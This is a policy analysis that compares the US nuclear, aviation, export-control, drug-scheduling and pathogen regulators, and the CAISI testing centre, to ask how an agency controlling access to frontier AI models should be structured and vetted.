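The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and also to decide whether each reactor was safe enough to license. Combining the two jobs made some sense at first, because hardly anyone outside the commission and its laboratories understood reactors, and a separate regulator would have had few people to hire. An agency trying to hire experts on frontier AI models has the same difficulty today.

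The first public sign of conflict came in 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build the experimental Fermi reactor near Detroit. The commission's own panel of safety experts advised that nobody yet knew enough to be confident the reactor would be safe there. The commission at first kept this advice from the public, and it issued the construction permit anyway. Trade unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, because the commission would have to consider safety again before the reactor could operate. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

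The commission also held back estimates of the harm an accident could do. A 1957 study estimated that a very bad accident could kill up to 3,400 people. Scientists revised the study in the mid-1960s, when companies were planning much larger reactors, and got far worse figures. The commission did not release the revision until 1973.

By then the commission was in trouble over emergency cooling for reactors. If a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. In tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped from a small model of a reactor instead of cooling it. The commission wrote interim rules for these systems and, in 1972, opened hearings on them. Some of its own specialists testified that they doubted the rules.

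The commission repeatedly kept unwelcome findings to itself, so outsiders had little reason to trust its approvals, including the sound ones. A separate agency might also have approved the Fermi reactor. In 1974 Congress gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. It did this partly because of the conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. After the oil embargo of 1973, politicians also wanted one agency to run research on every source of energy, and licensing reactors didn't belong there.

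### Is the NRC too cautious?

The NRC did not approve construction of any new power reactor between 1979 and 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work applying for design certification. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023.

Critics blame the NRC's incentives. The public will hold its officials responsible for an accident, but not for the smoke from a coal-fired power station that stays open because nobody built a reactor. President Trump made a similar complaint in a May 2025 executive order and told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

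The critics overstate the NRC's responsibility. Power companies began cancelling reactors in the 1970s, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and construction costs rose. NuScale's first project collapsed ten months after the certification because too few utilities had signed up to buy the electricity. Still, six years is a long time to certify a design. An AI gatekeeper whose only duty was to prevent attacks would have similar incentives. If criminals hacked a hospital that was still waiting for access to a model, few people would blame the agency for the delay.

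In 2024, Congress told the NRC to license reactors in a way that does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power to society. That was a better solution than restoring the commission's promotional duty. An AI law could likewise require the agency that controls access to count the networks that defenders would repair with a new model. The agency would then have to consider the public's benefit without being responsible for any company's sales.

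### The FAA and the 737 MAX

Congress changed less at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. Critics argued that the FAA had been lenient with the airline because the agency had a duty to promote air travel, and that autumn Congress removed promotion from its mandate. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the agency's organisation or functions. The law still tells the FAA to encourage the development of civil aviation.

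Two decades later the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Two of the aircraft crashed this way, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing employees had done much of the certification work. The law lets the FAA delegate its checks to a manufacturer's staff, who act for the agency while the manufacturer pays them. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised about 1,500 such employees at Boeing.

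The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about 4 seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions.

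An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was a sound system. Both conclusions can be true, because the procedures allowed essential knowledge to stay inside Boeing. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that if the agency ended delegation, it would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself.

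The FAA therefore depended on Boeing regardless of its mandate. An AI gatekeeper would depend on developers for the same reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation firms but can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. After the MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA a say in which manufacturer employees act on its behalf and barred manufacturers from interfering with them. Federal law gives no equivalent protection to testers who work inside AI companies.

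### Advanced chips for Chinese buyers

The Commerce Department has partly separated promotion from restriction. Since 1987, one bureau has licensed exports and another has promoted them, but both answer to the Commerce Secretary. The 2018 export control law also directs the department to restrict exports only after fully considering the effect on the American economy.

The Commerce Department's recent decisions on AI chips are the most disputed test of whether an agency can both promote and restrict an industry. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Trump said the government would take 25% of the proceeds. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), journalists and Congress later learned that the department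 had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy the chips or build servers with them. Some had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

A month after that date, the department cut off Canadian programmers' access to Fable 5 on national security grounds. Chips give a rival a more lasting advantage than remote access to a model does, because their owner can train and run models that no American company can switch off.

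In defence of the approvals, none of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said in November that it had halted H200 shipments to China. In 2025 Lutnick had defended sales of a weaker chip, the H20, by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. An agency with no duty to promote industry might also accept that argument, because it concerns security as well as sales. The president had also decided beforehand that Nvidia could sell the H200. An independent licensing bureau might have rejected more of the buyers, but a bureau that had only been moved to another department would still have received his instructions.

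The department's handling of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is more troubling. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to the New York Times, Commerce agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman replied that the department had followed proper procedure with Megaspeed, but that doesn't explain its choice of approved buyers. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, which has not been established. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November the department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies.

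### CAISI's first three years

The department's AI testers began with a safety mandate. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, and late that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on a model from each company.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports that he promised the centre would keep AI systems secure, but also that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Its new tasks included "US dominance of international AI standards". In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) argued that the institute had set out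 to work with academics and civil society as well as companies, whereas the new centre served mainly as industry's contact. She added that the tension existed from the start, because NIST, which housed the institute, belongs to the Commerce Department.

The centre renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. White House officials then had the centre remove the announcement.

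CAISI has good engineers but not many, and the British institute has more than three times as many staff. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer's larger complaint is that nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but its results had little apparent influence on the decision.

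The centre has not kept a director for long either. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has run the centre temporarily since then.

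Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out Executive Order 14409. The White House responded that its agencies were working closely together. Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) objected. He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible, because other researchers and companies build on the results.

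The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which the centre released in July, found that the Chinese model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. That month the centre also published a joint study with the British institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST has also issued an incident-handling guide under the centre's newest name, CAISSI.

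Both of the July assessments concerned Chinese models, so the halt seems to have mainly affected reports about American ones. This may be innocent, since the new classified tests apply to models that American developers submit before release. But publishing the faults of foreign products while withholding those of domestic ones is what a promoter of American industry would do. Even the reports on Chinese models now cover less. Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to Lutnick that the latest ones left out findings on propaganda and censorship. The administration had told the centre in its own AI plan to study both and publish evaluations where appropriate.

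### Moving closer to the president

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the centre.

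Supporters say the move could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. The Fable 5 episode supports this argument, since the people who mattered in June were those with access to the president. The chief technology officer of Britain's institute also advises the prime minister, and Transformer considers the institute more influential than the American centre.

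Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies, or use test results against a company the president dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The critics' best evidence is that Cairncross, one of the officials now in charge, ordered the halt to publication.

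But the centre already had little independence in the Commerce Department. The White House removed Burns while Lutnick was his superior, and Lutnick has his own interest in how American companies fare. Access to the president would do less harm if the centre first had to record its findings in a form that no official could alter. The president could still overrule the findings, but everyone would know that he had.

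### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect regulators by setting up commissions with several members. The members served fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" or similar reasons. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and she sued.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be free to remove anyone who exercises it for him. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected FTC commissioners since 1935. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* explains that Roberts also wrote the opinion issued the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, which kept the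 protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. He relied on the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why only the agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt. She also predicted chaos over questions the majority had left open, such as whether the president can directly dismiss lower officials whom a department head appoints. The answer could affect the official in charge of testing AI models.

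The judgment directly covers only the FTC. But in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects it to reach other commissions that write binding rules, decide cases or sue companies. The NRC writes binding rules and decides cases, as would any agency with the power to license AI models. Trump had already dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. Congress can still give commissioners fixed terms, but probably can't stop a president from ending them early.

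A body that only tested models and published the results would have a slightly better argument for protection. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties", and a tester with no power to block a release arguably doesn't do that. The argument is still weak because the Court also said it was overruling whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

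### Protections that remain

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require the Senate to confirm the agency's leaders, and can require a commission to have a quorum or more than a simple majority before it acts. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would mean that the president's party needed at least one vote from the other party.

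These rules make it harder for the agency to act. If AI developers may release a model unless the agency objects, a deadlocked commission could not stop any release, but if they need approval first, it would block every one. A commission that had lost too many members to vote also could not suspend a dangerous model. Congress could avoid this by letting one official order a short suspension and requiring a vote of the full commission only to extend it.

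Independent funding can protect an agency from Congress, but it gives less protection from the president. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may draw its funds from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, requested no new money. Industry fees can give companies influence over an agency, as at the FDA. They can also make an agency's caution expensive for companies. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates and charges applicants by the hour, so a slower review costs them more.

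Courts protect companies better than they protect the public. A developer whose model the agency has blocked can show that it has lost money and ask a judge to review the decision, but someone who fears that the agency approved a model too easily usually can't show any personal injury until the harm has happened. The unions that challenged the Fermi permit lost at the Supreme Court. Court review is therefore better at correcting the excessive caution critics see in the NRC than the leniency the Atomic Energy Commission showed.

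A law requiring the testing centre to publish a summary of each assessment by a fixed date would help more against leniency. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules for how agencies do their work. The president could dismiss the director, but officials who withheld the summary would be breaking the law. The centre could leave out anything that would help an attacker and send the full version to congressional committees. Some companies might refuse voluntary tests because a harsh finding could become public. Congress could prevent that only by making the tests compulsory.

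## What goes wrong when an enforcement agency controls access?

Compulsory tests would need penalties for companies that skipped them. A government could provide these by giving control of access to an agency that already investigates and punishes people, as the United States does with drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, pursues drug traffickers and also decides which scientists may possess the same drugs. Its tightest controls cover Schedule I, the legal category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD. Scientists need the DEA's permission to study whether one of these drugs could treat an illness.

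### How a scientist gets permission

The procedure has four stages, according to *Synthetic Opioids*, a 2021 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

1. **State and university.** The scientist gets whatever licences the state requires, then the university's approval. An ethics board must also agree to any study on people.
2. **The DEA's first check.** The application lists the drug, the amount, the place and the security arrangements. Once it is complete, the DEA has 7 days to forward it to the FDA.
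3. **The FDA's review.** The FDA judges the scientific merit of the study and the scientist's qualifications. It has 30 days for a study on people and 21 days for other work.
4. **The DEA's decision.** The DEA inspects the laboratory, checks the background of everyone who will handle the drug, and decides.

The scientist must then keep the drug in a locked, solidly built cabinet, record how much is there, and renew the registration every year. To use more of the drug or change the experiment, the scientist must go through a similar process again. The DEA also had to approve each research plan for a Schedule I drug, even when the FDA was separately reviewing the same plan as a clinical trial (Ropes & Gray, *HALT Fentanyl Act*, 2025).

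The FDA and the DEA also share the decision about which drugs belong in Schedule I. According to Marks (2025), Congress meant health officials to settle the scientific questions and the attorney general to settle the law enforcement questions. The FDA's scientific findings bind the DEA, which can't control a drug if the FDA recommends against it. But the DEA claims "the final authority" over scheduling, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes.

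This safeguard works only if the scientists use it. The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) summarises Marks's complaint that when the DEA wanted MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I, the health department "merely repeated" the DEA's conclusions without producing independent evidence. In September 2026 GAO reported that the DEA's final decisions had matched the health department's recommendations in all 84 cases it checked, according to Mondaq's *"Marijuana" Rescheduling Delayed, Again* (2026). That could mean the DEA follows the scientists, or that they rarely contradict it. The Atlantic Council's proposal to make the Commerce Department wait for a written finding from CAISI would have the same weakness.

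### How long it takes

GAO obtained the DEA's records on 28 applications to study chemicals related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, between February 2018 and January 2020.

| Period | Median | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete application until the DEA sent it to the FDA | 5 days | 75 days |
| FDA review | 29 days | 141 days |
| Complete application until the final answer | 56 days | 216 days |

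A typical wait of two months is not outrageous, and the FDA seems to account for about half of it. But the figures exclude time spent on state and university approvals. Officials at the National Institutes of Health and some research organisations told GAO the whole process can take more than a year. The DEA did not supply detailed timings for other Schedule I drugs.

The DEA denies that its rules impeded research on fentanyl-related chemicals. It approved every scientist who applied to study them, and in July 2020 it had 819 active registrations for Schedule I research. But the approval rate doesn't account for scientists who never applied. Of the 27 active registrations for fentanyl-related chemicals, 13 were for detecting them and 6 were for work under DEA contracts. The other 8 were for other research into how to make the chemicals or what they do to the body. These figures don't show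 that people looking for medicines found the process easy, though detection may have been the most urgent work on new street drugs.

Several research organisations told GAO that scientists, especially students and junior researchers, study other drugs to avoid the process. GAO also cites works arguing that Schedule I has restricted medical research, including a 2017 review of cannabis research by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The evidence is weaker than the number of complaints suggests, because GAO interviewed 11 organisations and did not survey scientists, and nobody has a reliable count of the studies that people abandoned or never proposed.

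### One farm for research cannabis

From 1968 until 2021, the University of Mississippi was the only licensed grower of marijuana for research in the United States. It grew the plants under contract for a federal health institute. Scientists complained that its marijuana was weaker than what people bought in shops, and sometimes mouldy.

Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to become a second grower of marijuana for research. A DEA administrative judge recommended approval in 2007, but the agency refused in 2009, partly because it considered the University of Mississippi's supply adequate. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013. In 2016 the DEA announced that it would accept more growers, then left about 30 applications undecided for years. One applicant, the Scottsdale Research Institute in Arizona, sued in 2019 to force a decision. The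 DEA approved new growers in 2021, twenty years after Craker applied.

Health officials share the blame. One of the health department's institutes ran the Mississippi contract, and until 2015 the department put privately funded marijuana studies through an extra review that it didn't require for other drugs. But for decades the DEA had the power to license a second grower and did not use it.

In April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) moved FDA-approved marijuana products and state-licensed medical marijuana to the less restrictive Schedule III. Registered scientists can now study products from a state-licensed supplier if the supplier is also federally registered, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Controlled Substances Act Scheduling Changes For FDA-Approved Marijuana* (2026). The order also bars the DEA from counting the use of those products against a scientist's registration. Other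 marijuana remains in Schedule I. A DEA judge had not ruled on moving it when *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) described the parties' closing arguments in November.

### What Congress changed in 2025

Congress's HALT Fentanyl Act (2025) made the Schedule I controls on fentanyl-related chemicals permanent. It also eased the rules for research on every Schedule I drug, though that may not make the research easier in practice.

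The Act's main change is a faster route for studies that the federal health, defence or veterans' departments run or fund, and for drug trials under an FDA exemption. A scientist who already has a registration for Schedule I or II research sends the attorney general a notice and may start 30 days later. If a scientist without one applies, the DEA has 45 days to grant a registration or begin formal proceedings to refuse it. The Act also lets colleagues share a registration and lets scientists keep studying a drug that has just entered Schedule I while they apply, but it does not let them grow marijuana.

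Congress gave the attorney general six months, until 16 January 2026, to issue the rules. Marijuana Moment's *Attorney General Misses Deadline For Rules To Make It Easier To Study* reported that none had been issued by then. The rules were still missing in July, according to Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026). The group campaigns against drug prohibition, but government records support it on this point. The list of rules and notices that the DEA (2026) published from June to early November includes several new restrictions, one of which put the drug diphenidine in Schedule I, but none of the rules Congress required.

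Under the Act's terms, the changes apply from the day it became law, whether or not the rules have been issued. So a registered scientist with a federal grant should be able to send the notice, wait 30 days and begin. Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* describes one researcher who tried this but also filed an ordinary application as a precaution. Nobody answered the notice, and local DEA officers seemed largely unfamiliar with the law.

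### Why lawful users give up

The DEA's incentives resemble those that critics see in the NRC. If a scientist's drugs reach the street, the DEA has to explain how it happened, but it doesn't have to answer for treatments that go undiscovered because a study never began.

The DEA's record on deadlines fits this account. In 2008 Congress told it to create a registration for doctors who prescribe controlled drugs by video to patients they haven't examined in person. Congress later set a deadline of October 2019, which the DEA missed, according to Mondaq's *DEA Appears Close To Finalizing Telemedicine Special Registration* (2026). Psychiatric Times' *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the DEA's administrator signed the final rule on 30 November 2026.

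But the DEA has also been lenient with doctors. It has let them prescribe by video under temporary rules since March 2020. Its computers approved about 1.5 million registration renewals between 2022 and 2024 without review by any employee, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026). An agency concerned only with avoiding blame for diversion would have checked more of them. When a doctor loses a registration, patients complain within the week, but nobody knows which patients an abandoned study might have helped. The DEA may therefore be strictest where refusal provokes the fewest complaints. An agency controlling access to AI could make the same mistake by satisfying large banks and neglecting independent researchers.

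Criminal penalties give scientists a separate reason to avoid this research. UCLA's *The HALT Fentanyl Act and Impact on Research* warns staff that possessing the newly listed chemicals without a registration is illegal, even if they made or bought them before the law took effect. But paperwork and the stigma of working with illegal drugs also deter scientists, and GAO's interviews can't show how much of the avoidance comes from fear of prosecution.

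Unclear rules make both problems worse, because scientists can't tell what they can safely do and officials can decide as they like. The DEA told GAO that 70% of the research applications it received in 2019 were incomplete at first, and admitted it could explain the requirements better. GAO's *Drug Control* (2024) found that the DEA's guidance on religious exemptions from the drug laws gave no clear time frame for a decision, and that petitions took eight months or more. Health agencies can be just as vague. National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026) reports that GAO found the FDA had no formal policies on how its staff should evaluate drugs for scheduling.

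Clear rules can also restrict too much. The DEA defined fentanyl-related chemicals by their structure alone, so that everyone would know which ones were illegal. This definition may cover thousands of chemicals whose effects nobody knows. Health officials told GAO that a definition based partly on a chemical's effects would have reduced the need to correct mistakes later. By March 2021 they had analysed 15 of the chemicals and found that all were dangerous, which supported the DEA's decision. But in 1985 the DEA mistakenly put two chemicals similar to fentanyl in Schedule I, then removed them the next year because there was no evidence that people would abuse them. Rules that control AI models by the amount of computation used to train them are also clear, but they may restrict harmless models.

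Small institutions are probably the first to give up on getting access. A large university can pay a compliance office to learn the rules once and help fifty scientists, but a small college has to learn the same rules for a single scientist. A researcher at a small institution told GAO that he had no Schedule I registration because he couldn't manage the process without such help. The faster route under the HALT Act may widen this gap, since it is open only to scientists with federal backing or a formal drug trial. Any agency that demanded as much paperwork would have the same effect, even without the power to arrest anyone.

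### Why pilots report to NASA

People may also tell an agency less if it can punish them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

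In 1975 the FAA started a national reporting scheme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and offered pilots some protection from punishment. Many still didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, the space agency, took over the reports. It knows a great deal about aviation and has no power to punish pilots.

A pilot who has broken a rule sends NASA a report within 10 days. NASA's analysts remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped with the date. The FAA is not allowed to use the report to punish the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke the rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension on a pilot who produces the stamped slip.

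This immunity covers only inadvertent violations, and only if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of a rule in the previous five years. It doesn't apply if the incident shows that the pilot isn't competent to fly. Accidents and crimes are excluded altogether, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA has received well over a million reports and sends out warnings about the hazards they reveal. The reports can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report and some write mainly to get the immunity. A separate agency isn't the only solution. Since the 1990s, many airline employees have reported mistakes to committees that include an FAA official, under written agreements that limit punishment. People's belief in the promise matters most, and the promise is easier to believe when the agency receiving the report can't break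 it.

AI developers have reason to doubt such a promise. The Commerce Department closed Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's findings reached the government. One bill in Congress would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown. If the incident reports that the Super Intelligence Force may require went to a body with that power, an engineer who reported a serious flaw might cost her company weeks of sales.

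A legal duty to report would help, but it might also discourage developers from looking for flaws. Pilots usually know when they have flown at the wrong altitude, whereas developers find most jailbreaks only by paying people to search for them. A developer that searches less will have less to report. There is no good evidence yet that a reporting duty would lead developers to search less.

NASA's method would need changes for AI. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, so removing a name usually hides who wrote a report. Only a few companies make frontier models, and a description of the flaw might identify the developer. Immunity would therefore matter more than anonymity. It should cover developers who promptly report a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, but they should have to report actual attacks to an agency that can act on them. The Commerce Department's testing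 centre is a poor equivalent of NASA because, although it can't close a model, it belongs to the department that closed Fable 5.

### The case for an enforcer

Supporters of enforcement agencies can reply that people ignore rules when breaking them brings no penalty, as many people running clinical trials did when health officials avoided punishing them. The DEA is more willing to punish. From June to October 2026, it published more than 40 decisions in cases against individual doctors, pharmacies and other registrants, though it later rescinded one of those decisions. A company deciding whether to submit a dangerous model for testing would take such an agency seriously.

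Enforcement agencies also know how people cheat. Their investigators can interview witnesses, follow payments and go undercover. An FDA reviewer can tell whether an experiment makes sense, but may not notice that the applicant's laboratory doesn't exist. An agency that controls access to restricted AI models will need some of these investigative skills, because criminals will set up fake companies to get access.

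The DEA is worse at catching evasion than this suggests. In April 2025 it had fewer than 700 investigators for more than 1.9 million medical practitioners. The Inspector General found that it didn't routinely inspect them and relied mostly on complaints and tips. In a sample of 300 practitioners, 8 had arrests and periods of probation on their state records. DEA staff were supposed to refer all 8 for further review but referred only 2. The audit didn't cover scientists, whose laboratories the DEA does inspect. Still, it shows that an agency with investigators can end up trusting what applicants write on a form.

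An enforcement agency can check applicants' backgrounds and security without making the final decision on access. The FBI checks the backgrounds of people who want to work with dangerous pathogens but doesn't decide whether their research is worthwhile. The FDA already judges the science in drug research. Congress could let the DEA object to an applicant on specific grounds, such as a conviction or insecure drug storage, and otherwise let the FDA's approval stand.

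### From drugs to AI models

Schedule I makes it hard for scientists to get a drug and gather the evidence that would move it out of Schedule I. A similar problem has already appeared in AI, when the June shutdown interrupted the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's models. When an agency shuts out independent testers, it is harder to find out whether the agency's decision was right.

The burden of paperwork would almost certainly carry over too, since a rural hospital has no more spare staff than a small college. The effect of criminal penalties is conjecture, because Executive Order 14409 contains none for users and a hospital that wants to repair its network may be more persistent than a student choosing a thesis topic. The risk would be greatest if Congress made it a crime to possess certain open-weight models. Researchers who had downloaded a model legally might then be committing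 a crime by keeping it.

Long advance checks are less necessary for hosted models, because a developer can close a user's account within minutes. Closing an account doesn't undo an attack, so some advance checking is still needed. For organisations that have already passed one check, a notice and a 30-day wait, as in the HALT Act, would often be enough. The law should also protect anyone who goes ahead after officials fail to answer, or cautious users will keep filing the longer application as well.

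## Who should be admitted, and who should vet them?

If a gatekeeper allows a company to release a model but doesn't want everyone to use it, somebody has to choose the users. American officials have made similar choices about dangerous germs since the 1990s. In the Federal Select Agent Program, health and agriculture agencies decide which laboratories and scientists may keep organisms such as the anthrax bacterium, and the FBI checks each person's record. Companies and officials have chosen the users of the strongest AI models much less formally.

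### How a laboratory gets dangerous germs

Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the program to a 1995 fraud. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria. No law stopped him from owning them, but the supplier dealt only with established laboratories, so he faxed it a false letterhead with his home address. The supplier's staff became suspicious only when he called to complain about the delivery, and police found the vials unopened in his car.

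Congress responded in 1996 with a law that required anyone who sent or received listed germs to register, but not laboratories that already had them. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores that killed five people, and the FBI could not get a complete list of laboratories that had the bacterium. In response, Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that covered possession as well. The process now has five parts.

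1. **Registration.** A laboratory registers with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. It may give access only to people who have a legitimate need, and it sends the government their names and identifying details such as fingerprints.
2. **The records check.** The FBI looks for eight disqualifying facts. They include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge and unlawful presence in the country. Citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism also fail, unless they are permanent residents.
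3. **The decision.** The FBI reports its result, and the CDC or the Department of Agriculture grants or refuses access. Officials may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of links to terrorism or of working for a foreign power.
4. **Inspection.** Officials visit the laboratory and must approve each transfer of a listed germ in advance. They can suspend or revoke a registration.
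5. **Appeal.** A person or laboratory can appeal a refusal in writing and then go to court. The government may show a judge sensitive evidence in private.

The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. During that year it granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, or about one refusal for every 234 approvals. Seven of the 18 were refused for being in the country unlawfully. The refusal rate may be low because laboratories don't put forward people who would fail, or because the check misses most of the people who would be dangerous.

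A criminal record check would certainly miss someone who turned to crime after passing it. Investigators concluded that the anthrax spores mailed in 2001 presumably came from a federal laboratory. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs must therefore also judge whether each employee is suitable, before granting access and for as long as the employee has it.

From 2004 to 2010, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of losses and accidental releases but no reports of theft. Officials confirmed one loss in 3,412 transfers. There are no comparable figures from before the rules, so this record doesn't show that the rules prevented thefts. A person with some training can also collect many of the listed germs from nature, and the rules do little about this, just as a rule on hosted models does little about someone running an open-weight model.

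### What the stricter rules did to research

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) used published papers on anthrax and Ebola to examine whether the laws of 2001 and 2002 drove scientists away. They counted papers and authors before and after 2002, traced who wrote with whom, and compared the number of papers with the research money awarded. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and that the rules do not cover.

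Scientists published more papers on both regulated germs after 2002, and more institutions took part, but each paper cost much more. The first two columns of figures are those Morse reports from the study, and the last is calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
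| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unregulated germ also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the unregulated germ's increase leaves a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

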